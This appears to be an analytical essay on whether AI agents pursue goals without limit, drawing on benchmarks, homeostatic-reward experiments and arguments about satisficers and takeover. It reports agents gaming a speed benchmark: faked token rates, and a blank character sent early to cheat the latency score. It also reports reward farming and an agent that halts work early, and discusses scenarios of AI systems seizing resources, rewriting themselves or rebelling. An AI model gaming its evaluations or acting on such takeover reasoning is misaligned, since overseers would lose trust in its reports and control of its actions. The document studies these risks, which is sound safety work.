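If training on a loss that never reaches its minimum made models pursue goals without limit, they should be especially persistent when given a goal with no upper limit. *InferenceBench* (2026) sets such a goal. An AI agent gets a language model, an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and two hours to make the model answer requests as fast as possible. It can install or write any software. Its score is the model's speed relative to that of a basic program, which has no maximum, and its instructions are to keep improving the score until time runs out.

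In April 2026, the researchers tested 15 agent configurations, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and GLM, on four tasks. The tasks measured the delay before the first token, the time per token, the number of requests per second under heavy load, and a combination of all three. Each agent attempted each task three times, making 180 runs. If an agent quit early, a program restarted it. The researchers also checked that the language model still answered accurately and that the agent had not cheated. A run counted as no improvement if it failed either check or left no working server.

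The best agent was slower than an automatic search through the settings of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models:

| Method | Speed relative to the basic program |
|---|---|
| vLLM with default settings | 4.05 |
| Best agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8.08 |
| Random search | 10.20 |
| Best automatic search | 11.53 |

The agents tried few alternatives. In the median run, the agent launched vLLM with only one set of non-default settings in two hours. Agents tried none in 31% of runs and three or more in only 2%. In 94% of runs, the final server used vLLM, although the instructions named other options. When agents restarted a server, they used the same settings 81% of the time.

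An agent can declare itself finished, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in one run. It had a working server after 28 minutes and then tried two small changes, but it stopped experimenting after a restart ran out of memory. For roughly the last 90 minutes, it only checked that the server was ready and restated its plan. At one point it wrote, "The current server is already valid and passing the checks", and said that further changes might break it.

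Other agents got absurdly high scores by cheating. One server reported 118 million tokens per second. Two agents independently made their servers send a blank character before reading the prompt, so the first token appeared to arrive within 3 milliseconds. The researchers disqualified 11 of the 180 runs for breaking the rules.

### Satiation, habit or lack of skill

Lack of skill explains some of the poor results. The agents knew about the relevant techniques, and 96% of transcripts mentioned quantisation, which speeds up a model by storing its numbers less precisely. But they often failed to test their ideas properly or to keep the best server they had found. Counting the best valid server from each run, instead of the final one, raises Claude Opus 4.6's score from 3.89 to 7.77. Under heavy load, every agent scored lower on average than vLLM with default settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed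 the checks in all its runs on that task but scored 33.9, compared with 48.7 for the defaults, so it would have done better to stop sooner.

Habit probably matters too, because the results depended heavily on how the instructions described the work. In one experiment, the researchers kept the goal the same but told agents to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time, record each result and save the last 15 minutes for checks. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 2.25 to 8.61, and 11 of its 12 runs passed the checks, up from 5. GPT-5.4's score rose only from 5.08 to 5.51. In another experiment, removing the list of possible optimisations cut GPT-5.4's score to 2.62 but hardly changed Claude Opus 4.7's.

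Training could easily produce such a habit. Many programming tasks end when the code passes its tests, both in human-written examples and in reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. These tasks would provide many examples of stopping at the first working version and few of spending another hour making it faster. *InferenceBench* has no data on how developers trained the models, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

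A satiated agent would stop because the server was fast enough and resume work if the server became too slow. The agents did restart crashed servers, usually with the same settings, which is consistent with satiation but also with a habit of repairing whatever breaks.

The results with longer time limits are harder to explain by satiation. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 2.42 with one hour to 3.37 with two, then fell to 3.31 with four and 3.24 with eight. A satiated agent would have left its server alone, so its score would have stayed level. The researchers attribute the decline partly to more runs that failed or broke the rules, and suggest that extra time gives agents more chances to make risky late changes or overwrite a working server. A more direct test would be to slow down a working server without breaking it and see whether the agent went back to work.

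## Experiments with bounded goals

To test satiation directly, researchers need a goal for which they know how much is enough. The usual model is biological. Animals keep their temperature, water and blood sugar close to certain levels, and too much or too little of any of these can harm them. Researchers have trained simulated agents on rewards that copy this pattern, and have asked language models to hold a quantity near a target.

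### Rewarding the reduction of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use the word "drive" for the distance between an agent's internal state and its ideal state, or set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose that the rubbish-collecting robot's battery works best at level 8 on its scale from 0 to 10, because a full charge wears it out. If the drive is (8 − level)², one unit of charge earns the following:

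| Battery level before charging | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Charging from 4 to 8 therefore earns

(16 − 9) + (9 − 4) + (4 − 1) + (1 − 0) = 16

Every drive between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After any number of actions,

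total reward = drive at the start − drive at the end

The drive is never below zero, so the total cannot exceed the drive at the start. A robot that starts at battery level 4 cannot earn more than 16 points from charging, however long it runs. Draining the battery to recharge it does not help, because going from 8 back to 4 loses the same 16 points that recharging earns. The boat that circled for points had no such limit, since hitting a target again always added to its score.

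This total ignores the route. A robot that charges at once and a robot that waits at level 4 until the last moment both earn 16. Keramati and Gutkin therefore have the agent discount future rewards, which means multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is below 1. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at successive steps of an endless task, the same cancellation gives

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + ...)

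The cap is still D₀, but the agent now gets the most reward by keeping the drive low at every step, especially in the near future. At γ = 0.99, charging immediately gives a return of 15.9, while waiting 96 steps first gives 6.0. A reward that penalises the drive itself at each step, such as −(n − 10)² for n pieces of rubbish, has the same best policy.

The curved drive also makes gambles unattractive. From level 6, a guaranteed gain of two units of charge earns 4 points. A gamble with equal chances of gaining zero or four units earns nothing either way, because level 10 is as far from the set point as level 6.

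### Agents that learned to regulate themselves

In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at a time, without knowing at first which direction was better. They ran 100,000 such agents for 1,500 moves each. The average position approached the set point, and no agent got more than 61 units from it.

In another simulation, a thirsty agent could press a key for water. It pressed more often as it learned what the key did, then less often as its water level neared the set point, where it stopped. In one version, half of each portion went straight into the stomach, so the agent could not taste that half. Each press then seemed less rewarding, so the agent drank more slowly, but it drank the same total amount because the set point determined when it stopped.

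The agent judges each drink by its taste, because the body takes time to absorb water. The cap on total reward depends on that judgement being right. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek the calorie-free sweetener saccharin because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. A faulty charger could cause a similar problem for the robot if it registered one unit of charge at every visit but left the battery at 4. If the robot calculated its reward from the charger's reading, every visit would earn 7 and the total would have no limit.

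*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes how later researchers combined these rewards with deep neural networks, camera images and physical robots. One of the most detailed tests is in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024), which used PPO to train a neural network to control the eight joints of a simulated four-legged animal. The animal lived in an enclosure with ten red and ten blue food balls. It had separate levels of a red and a blue nutrient, each with a set point of zero. Both levels fell by 0.00015 at every step, and eating a ball raised the level of its colour by 0.1, so the animal had to eat one ball of each colour about every 670 steps, or 33 seconds of simulated time, to stay near the set points. An episode ended early if either level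 rose above 1 or fell below −1, so the animal could die of overeating as well as of hunger.

Apart from small penalties for bad posture and effort, all the reward came from reducing the drive. The animals learned to walk, find food, and choose the colour they lacked. In a second version, the animal's body could use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other. The animals trained in this version ate only when they were short of both.

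This is satiation. Over a long life, such an animal would eat food with no set limit on the total, but only as fast as its body used it up.

Yoshida and colleagues then fixed the network's parameters and changed the food so that every ball contained the same mixture of both nutrients. If a ball contained 0.08 units of red and 0.02 of blue, an animal that lacked 0.1 units of blue had to eat five balls, which also gave it 0.4 units of red. Even the best compromise left the animal with too much of one nutrient or too little of the other, but with mixtures like this the animals ate more than that compromise required. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that animals short of blue kept collecting blue balls, as they had in training, despite already having too much red. As with the agents that hoarded keys, a rule that had worked in training led to excess when the environment changed.

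When Yoshida and colleagues gave the drive for the blue nutrient up to 16 times the weight of the drive for red, the animals controlled their red level less closely, eating both too much and too little red.

### A button that resets the needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) used two small grid worlds to test whether capping a reward, which limits what any trick can earn, makes it safe from exploitation. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns almost 1 point if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it takes all the time allowed.

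Metoyer's agents also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1, until the agent relieved it. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, the most an agent could earn in one episode by relieving its needs.

Some agents had an extra action, a "button" that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start of an episode earned the whole 0.75. Later presses only won back what the agent had lost as its needs grew. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, it reaches 0.1 sixteen steps after a press, and the agent loses 0.03 points in total. Pressing the button again then earns back the same 0.03.

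Metoyer trained 20 agents with PPO in each setting, and counted a training run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end. In some settings, the program also normalised the advantages, much as GRPO does:

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalised | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
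| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Altogether, agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it.

An agent could earn more by finishing the task than by giving up on it. One that pressed the button once and then reached the DoorKey goal in 17 steps, a typical shortest route, would earn about 1.7 points before discounting. One that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. After the experiments, Metoyer searched for good routes in 200 random layouts of each task. These routes, with one or two button presses on the way, earned at least 1.46 points in every layout, even after discounting. The trained DoorKey agents that had the button typically earned only 0.69 to 0.72 when Metoyer replayed them.

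These agents did not press the button constantly either. They pressed it on between 6% and 27% of steps, depending on the setting, whereas an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14%. Their choices were close to random overall. The entropy of their choices was equivalent to choosing evenly among 6.3 to 6.9 of the seven actions, compared with 1.1 to 3.1 actions for agents without the button.

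They kept their needs low, with an average drive between 0.018 and 0.043. They also pressed more often when needs grew faster, much as a heater runs more often in a colder room. With normalisation, they pressed about every 16 steps at the slower growth rate and every 4 steps at the faster one, so each need would grow by about 0.1 between presses in both cases.

Metoyer suggests an explanation for the agents' failure but did not test it. An agent that presses at random already gets nearly all the relief available, so the reward for relief teaches it little except when to press. That reward also arrives constantly, while an agent that acts almost at random rarely reaches the goal. With normalisation, the frequent rewards for relief may therefore outweigh an occasional success.

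The first part of this explanation agrees with a calculation from Metoyer's reward formula. At the slower growth rate, an agent that chooses at random among all seven actions earns about 0.69 points after discounting if only the button relieves its needs. The trained agents earned 0.69 to 0.71, so training had improved their relief very little. At the faster rate, random choice earns about 0.55 and the trained agents earned 0.70 to 0.72, which suggests they had learned something about when to press.

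The second part is harder to check. Without normalisation, agents with the button also failed, but so did all the agents that Metoyer trained on the task reward alone.

The button mostly prevented agents from learning the task, and seldom caused them to abandon a task they already knew. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the button, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically within about 27,000 of the 2 million training steps, so the failures were not due to agents never reaching the goal. Of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to solve the task before failing.

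With normalisation, agents trained only on the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the same needs without the button raised this to 20 of 20 at the slower growth rate, and adding the button as well reduced it to 1 of 20.

Charging for the button solved the problem:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical presses per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 27 |
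| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 |

An agent acting at random presses about 91 times in a full episode. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, that loses about 9.1 points, twelve times the most that relief can earn, so training strongly discourages frequent pressing. Metoyer had not expected such a small penalty to work. The preregistered prediction was that agents would solve the task in only 3 of the 20 runs with this penalty.

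Metoyer trained all these agents with nearly the same PPO settings and did not vary the entropy bonus, which could matter because the failed agents' choices stayed so close to random. The experiments therefore show that a bounded reward can impair learning under one common method, but not how often this would happen under others.

### Picking up the same key

Agents without the button had another way to exploit their needs. They could pick up the key, drop it, and pick it up again once the need to pick things up had grown back. Metoyer calls this farming. With normalisation, it became more common in DoorKey as the needs grew faster:

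| Growth of needs per step | Runs that farmed |
|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |

Farming also scored poorly. Metoyer tested farmers from a setting with even faster growth, 1/20 per step, on the 200 layouts. They kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and scored −0.94 points on average after discounting. The best solving route Metoyer found in each layout scored at least 0.97. Farming was still better than letting all three needs reach their maximum, which would score about −2.1. Training may therefore have moved these agents from a very bad policy to a less bad one and left them there, like the agents that settled for a mediocre answer.

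At a growth rate of 1/40, 9 of the 20 agents trained with normalisation farmed, compared with none of the 20 trained without it. This agrees with the earlier calculation that rescaling can turn small differences in reward into strong training signals, although Metoyer did not isolate the mechanism. Turning normalisation off is not a general remedy, because without it, agents trained only on the task reward failed to learn DoorKey at all.

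In KeyCorridor, farming did not last. At the fastest growth rate, agents typically peaked at about 28 key pick-ups per episode early in training. By the end of training, they usually picked up the key once or twice and solved the task in every run.

For comparison, Metoyer trained agents on a fixed bonus for every pick-up and every change to a door. The bonus did not depend on any need, so the total had no cap. All 20 agents collected it repeatedly, even without normalisation. They picked up objects about 297 times per episode, close to the maximum of 320 (an episode has 640 steps, and dropping a key and picking it up again takes two).

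This comparison bears directly on whether behaviour can be inferred from the loss. Without normalisation, the same training method in the same game produced farming in every run with the uncapped bonus and in no run with the capped reward. The two setups differed in whether repeating an action kept earning more reward.

### Language models with targets to hold

Bounded goals can also come from instructions instead of training. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave such goals to two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each step, a model received the current levels, its latest reward and the history of earlier steps as text, and replied with the amounts to consume. Each model attempted each of four tasks ten times, with 100 steps per attempt.

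In the simplest task, the model had to keep one level near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models mostly succeeded. They did worse when they had to keep two independent levels, A and B, near a target of 100 each. The most extreme published run came from GPT-4o mini:

| Step | Amount of B consumed | B compared with target | A compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | +3 | +4 |
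| 10 | 10 | +24 | −2 |
| 31 | 15 | +309 | +6 |
| 35 | 35 | +418 | +6 |
| 45 | 80 | +955 | −2 |
| 99 | 325 | +10,984 | −6 |
| 100 | 0 | +10,978 | +3 |

The model's input showed throughout that B was too high, and its reward fell when a level was too far above or below its target. It still kept A close to its target. At step 99, A was 6 units too low, and at step 100 the model consumed exactly 6 units of A and none of B.

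In another run, GPT-4o mini held both levels near their targets for about 40 steps and then let B rise to more than 200 units above its target. The model increased its consumption of B to 10 units per step and, near the end, reduced it one unit at a time to 3.

The third task had no targets. The model divided 10 units per step between two quantities, and each additional unit of a quantity was worth less than the one before, so a balanced split was best. GPT-4o mini began one run with 5 units of each. It then moved one unit per step from the first quantity to the second until it was taking 0 and 10, and kept that split for the remaining 95 steps. The totals ended at 125 and 1,105, even though the instructions for this run included a hint about balance. Claude 3.5 Haiku also stopped collecting one quantity in a run without the hint.

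In the fourth task, the model harvested food that grew back more slowly when less of it was left. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, while GPT-4o mini took too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation while the stock stayed at its maximum of 20, so it could have taken more without reducing the supply. A general tendency to seek more does not explain this run.

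Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these excerpts to illustrate the failures and did not report how often each failure occurred. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, a post about the project by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, argues that averages would hide the patterns, because runs go wrong at different steps and either quantity may be the one that runs away. The post adds that some runs succeeded to the end, and that models usually did not recover once they went wrong. The logs are public, so other researchers could count the failures.

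### Copying, maximising or adding up

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following its instructions. It may assume, from its training, that more is always better. Or its training may have added different rewards together in a way that makes it acceptable to neglect one. They also suggest that long, repetitive tasks may gradually shift a model's internal activations, somewhat as boredom or tiredness affects people. They did not run experiments to separate these possibilities, but the published numbers give some clues.

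Copying fits the numbers well. From step 31 of the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of B, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. At step 46, after consuming 80 units of B, it stopped to top up A. At the next step it consumed 85 units of B, as if continuing an interrupted sequence. The countdown from 10 to 3 and the gradual move from an even split to 0 and 10 are also simple number patterns.

A model that was simply maximizing B would have had no reason to increase its consumption by five units at a time. The task allowed 325 units at step 99, so the model could presumably have consumed that much from the start. It also would not have cut its consumption from 10 to 3 units near the end of the other run.

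The upward direction of the failures is weak evidence that the models preferred more. In the tasks with targets, a model could raise a level but could lower it only by consuming nothing and waiting for random changes to bring it down. Repeating almost any amount often enough would push the level too high, so a model that was carelessly copying amounts would look like one that preferred more. Letting the model also remove units would show whether copying sends the level down as often as up.

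Adding rewards together could explain the third task better than the second. Suppose a model treats every unit of either quantity as worth one point. Any split of 10 units earns 10 points, so taking only one quantity is as good as taking both. If the value of a quantity is instead its square root, an even split earns √5 + √5, or about 4.5, while taking only one earns √10, or about 3.2, so balance matters. But when two rewards each peak at a target, their sum is still highest when both levels are on target, so adding alone doesn't explain why a model would overshoot by 10,000 units.

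Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours copying as the explanation and leaves open why the failures occur only when a model has more than one objective. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the history of earlier steps, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the models did not strictly need. A model would then have no earlier actions to copy, so if it still overshot, something else would have to be the cause.

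If copying is the cause, cross-entropy training may have contributed to it. Sequences such as 15, 20, 25 usually continue in the training text, so a model trained to predict that text learns to continue them. A loss with a reachable minimum would produce the same habit from the same text.

Both models are now old, and were small even for their time. More recent models can also stop too late or too early, as *HarnessBank* (2026) reports of Qwen3.6-27B, but those tasks involved finding answers rather than maintaining a level, so they do not test whether the model would hold two targets for 100 steps.

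## Would a limit survive in a more capable agent?

None of the agents in these experiments could have done much harm by pursuing its goal without limit. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider agents far more capable than people. Their argument starts from an agent's preferences, so if they are right, the preferences of a system trained on squared error would be just as hard to satisfy as those of one trained on cross-entropy.

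### One preference that never runs out

A person can have enough oxygen and still want to improve the world, so the two preferences together have no limit. Applied to an AI system, this argument has four premises:

1. The system has many preferences.
2. At least one of them never runs out.
3. More resources always help with that one.
4. Taking the resources costs the system's other preferences less than it gains.

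The conclusion is that the system will take all the resources it can get. Yudkowsky and Soares think messier goals make premise 2 more likely. For example, if each of a system's 50 preferences independently had a 5% chance of being insatiable, there would be a 92% chance that at least one was.

Premise 4 is less secure. Suppose covering a meadow with solar panels would add 0.001 to the value of an agent's one unsatisfied preference, but the agent also cares about the people who use the meadow and would count their loss as 0.01. The agent would leave the meadow alone, though it would cover an identical meadow that nobody used. Similarly, many people would accept easy money but would not steal it.

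Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood. A superintelligence would give up a little by leaving humanity alone, so it would need a reason to do it. The argument therefore depends on whether the system cares enough about anything that its expansion would damage, which can't be determined by summing preferences.

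### Doubt about a finished job

Even a goal that sounds finite may leave something to do. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. It could always spend more energy making sure that the car was red. This argument needs three premises:

1. The agent is never completely certain that it has succeeded.
2. More effort always makes success a little more likely.
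3. The agent loses nothing it values by making the effort.

Suppose that an effort of x gives a probability of success of

p = 1 − e^(−x)

The probability of success rises with every unit of effort, so if effort carries no penalty, no amount is best. If success is worth 1 and each unit of effort carries a penalty of c, the agent should stop when the marginal gain from effort, e^(−x), equals c, which gives x = log(1/c). The best effort is about 4.6 when the penalty is 0.01 per unit, and about 13.8 when it is 0.000001.

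This resembles cross-entropy in the one-weight model, where a weight of 13.8 also left a loss of about one in a million and a small penalty on the weight created a finite optimum. But the agent chooses x by comparing possible outcomes in the world, while a training program changes w to lower a loss on examples, so a weight of 13.8 does not mean the network has made any effort.

How far the agent goes depends on how quickly extra effort stops helping. If the probability of failure falls as 1/(1 + x) instead of e^(−x), the best effort is much larger:

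| Cost per unit of effort | Best effort if failure falls as e^(−x) | Best effort if failure falls as 1/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 99 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 999 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

A more capable agent may also put in less effort yet have a larger effect on the world. Suppose that better tools make each unit of effort a thousand times as effective, so that the probability of failure is e^(−1,000x). With a penalty of 0.01 per unit, the optimal effort falls from 4.6 units to 0.0115, but that achieves what 11.5 units would have achieved before. Penalizing effort is therefore a poor way to limit an agent's effects, such as how much land it uses.

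### Gains to defend

An agent that has succeeded may also want to protect what it has achieved. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it would build defences around the car so nobody could repaint it. They also suggest that an agent guarding something until the end of time would want the universe's resources in case distant aliens arrived millions of years later.

This argument depends on how long the agent cares about the result. If the car has a one-in-a-million chance of being repainted each year, the risk over ten years is 0.001%, which justifies almost no effort to prevent it. Over ten million years, repainting is nearly certain without a defence. An agent that wants the car to be red until Friday has no reason to protect the colour after that. But its training might not teach it the deadline. If every training episode ended by Friday, "keep the car red until Friday" and "keep the car red"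 would fit the training equally well, just as "stop at ten" and "take all there are" did when there were only ten items.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an AI system that can be satisfied might not be until it has a whole solar system. It might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival, or it might take Earth's resources because they were the nearest. An agent with a limit is therefore safe only if the limit is low enough and the agent reaches it without doing harm.

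### Three ways to want enough

People often use "satisficer" for several kinds of agent, and these arguments apply differently to each. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1955. According to *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026), he thought that real organisms cannot search for the best of all options, and proposed that they look for one that is acceptable on every criterion. Reinhard Selten, who built on Simon's work, warned against confusing this approach with optimisation under cognitive constraints.

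Suppose that an agent wants nine paperclips, the stock example of a harmless goal in AI safety. It could be any of these:

| Agent | How it chooses | Would it count its nine paperclips forever? | Would it make a billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | Accepts any plan expected to yield at least nine | Possibly | Possibly |
| Maximiser of a bounded utility | Picks the plan with the highest expected value, where paperclips beyond nine add nothing | Yes, if counting is free and reduces doubt | Only as insurance against having fewer than nine |
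| Agent with a cost on effort | Picks the plan with the highest value minus cost | No, once counting costs more than it adds | Yes, if each paperclip is worth more than it costs |

A plan with a 10^(−100) chance of producing 10^101 paperclips yields ten paperclips on average, so the satisficer may accept it, while the maximiser of a bounded utility would treat it as almost worthless. A penalty on effort makes an agent stop only if further gains eventually become smaller than the penalty, so an agent that values every paperclip equally may never stop.

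### Could a satisficer become a maximiser?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong doubted that a satisficer would stay one. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, compares two worlds, one with an agent that maximises some utility U and one with an agent that satisfices it:

expected U with a maximiser ≥ expected U with a satisficer

The maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected U, and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish maximisers.) Suppose a satisficer can rewrite its own program, and reaching its target by other means would take a complicated plan. Its easiest option may be to turn itself into a maximiser and leave the planning to its new self.

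A reader replied with an example in which a satisficer has to change. It has a target of nine paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine, but it gets ten if it refuses. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects an average of 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expects an average of 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its target by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

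Other readers pointed out that the satisficer could plan the whole game in advance and decide to refuse the nine, without rewriting itself. It would then act like a maximiser in this game, but it could still choose the mildest plan when several reached the target. They also noted that a maximiser of a bounded utility has no reason to change, because it values ten paperclips no more than nine and so can expect 8.5 whatever it does. Armstrong accepted this but replied that such an agent is already a maximiser. He wrote that if it wanted exactly nine paperclips, it might take over the universe to build ever better ways of checking the number.

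If an agent is already above its target, both changing and staying the same are acceptable, so the inequality doesn't prove that satisficers will usually change. Something else has to determine which it does. But Armstrong's argument does show that satisficing permits maximising, so a developer cannot rely on the target alone.

In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong tried to rule out maximising by giving the agent an upper limit as well. The agent wants the expected value of U to lie within a range, such as 4 to 6, so it rejects a plan worth 10. However, it could toss a coin, carrying out the extreme plan on heads and doing nothing on tails, which gives an expected value of 5. It could also avoid information that might move its estimate out of the range.

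*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an algorithm that can instead move an agent away from maximising. The agent starts with a target range for its expected total and adjusts the range as it acts. A satisficer is the special case in which the top of the range is the highest total possible. After some steps, the top of the adjusted range can be below the maximum, and the agent then avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

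### The lazy person's servant

Laziness seems like another way to limit an agent. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons why it might fail:

1. A lazy agent avoids its own work, but does not mind if something else works hard.
2. A sufficiently capable agent can easily build a hard-working servant or change itself.
3. Training against excessive effort produces only a "surface patch", which fails as the agent becomes more capable.

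They compare the agent to a lazy person who gets the chance to create a servant that will do all the work forever. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter page for the same book, adds that a lazy AI system would not object to curing its laziness if the cure took little effort.

The first two points agree with the effort calculation. If the agent is penalised only for its own work, handing further work to a servant adds no penalty, and the limit disappears. The obvious remedy is to count everything that anyone does on the agent's behalf, so that using a servant doesn't reduce the penalty. But the agent would have to recognise its own influence in a long chain of events, and Armstrong considered it very tricky to write a rule against unleashing a maximiser or anything similar.

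The third point is a prediction, and little evidence supports it. Yudkowsky and Soares base it mainly on their view that unrestrained planning is simpler and more stable, but they do not define simplicity in a measurable way. The simulated animals trained on homeostatic rewards learned stable limits on eating, but they could not build other agents to work for them.

Developers may not want lazy systems. According to *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, AI companies have retrained models that seemed lazy to push harder, and will keep doing so because difficult work needs initiative. In a 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares says a system "wants" an outcome, in a purely behavioural sense, if it keeps bringing that outcome about despite obstacles. Long projects are full of obstacles, so he expects systems that can complete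 them to want things in this sense, although not necessarily the things their developers intended.

But an agent can be persistent and still have a limit. A robot could find its way to its charger around every closed door, charge to level 8 and stop. It would still want a charged battery in Soares's sense. His essay gives a reason to expect capable agents to be hard to divert, which is dangerous if their goals are wrong, but not a reason to expect them to pursue those goals without limit.

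### Skilled agents that do not want the world

An agent can also perform well without preferences about the whole world. Chess programs beat every human player while considering only legal moves, and they never try to win by threatening their opponents. A trading agent could prefer the most profitable legal trade. It would have no reason to break the law for more profit, because its preference covers its actions as well as their results.

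Such an agent can be consistent. A robot that only twitches is an ideal maximiser of a utility function that gives 1 for twitching and 0 for everything else. So we can't infer how many resources an agent wants from the fact that it maximises some utility function. According to a review published beneath Soares's essay, an AI system could also want both to complete a long project and to act with integrity, and the second could outweigh the first when they conflict.

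Limits are difficult to train. Developers can measure a trading agent's profit every day, for example, but may not discover for years whether a trade was legal. If they mostly reward profit, they may get an agent that mostly pursues it. They could reduce this problem by putting more money and effort into supervision.

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose a different kind of restraint, which doesn't require the agent ever to have enough. They would train AI systems to value an amount of money w at roughly

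u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This is the formula from the effort example, with money in place of effort. The agent always prefers more money, but it values the whole universe only slightly more than a few hundred dollars. Suppose it believes a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding and there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate. If the rebellion were certain to succeed, no payment would be enough.

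Thornley and MacAskill also argue that a capable agent would have little reason to abandon these preferences on reflection. The agent maximises an expected utility, so the usual arguments that inconsistent preferences lose money do not apply to it. This partly answers the worry that restraint is unstable, since a limit on risk-taking can be part of what the agent maximises rather than a separate constraint. Such a limit does not stop the agent from taking resources that are free and safe to take.

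The early evidence on training is encouraging but limited. Thornley and MacAskill report that in initial experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also trained models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to be risk-averse, and their risk aversion extended beyond the training situations. The paper leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for developers to buy the models' cooperation.

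Without such training, many models are becoming less risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens in a game, worth 10 on average, and looked for the guaranteed amount each model valued equally. GPT-4.1's amount was 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6's was 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. But Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose. The researchers conclude that greater capability need not make a model risk-neutral. However, a model's choices in these lotteries may not predict what it would do with real power.

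### Paying for cheap preferences

If a system's unintended preferences have a low limit, developers could satisfy them, as Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposes in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*. He compares such preferences to hunger. A hungry person can be good, but may steal if honest work doesn't provide food. His main candidate is a desire for a high score, which training might create and developers could satisfy with almost no effort.

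Developers would first have to find out how much payment is enough for the system. On a range of tasks, they would offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with, for example, a 99% chance of the inexpensive reward it most prefers. They would adjust the payment until the system was roughly indifferent between the two. Once deployed, the system would receive that payment unless developers caught it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

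If all its unintended preferences are cheap, the system should try to take over only when

probability of success > 0.99 × probability that developers pay

A system that is 90% sure of being paid would need to be more than 89% confident of success. If it were only 50% sure of being paid, 50% confidence would be enough.

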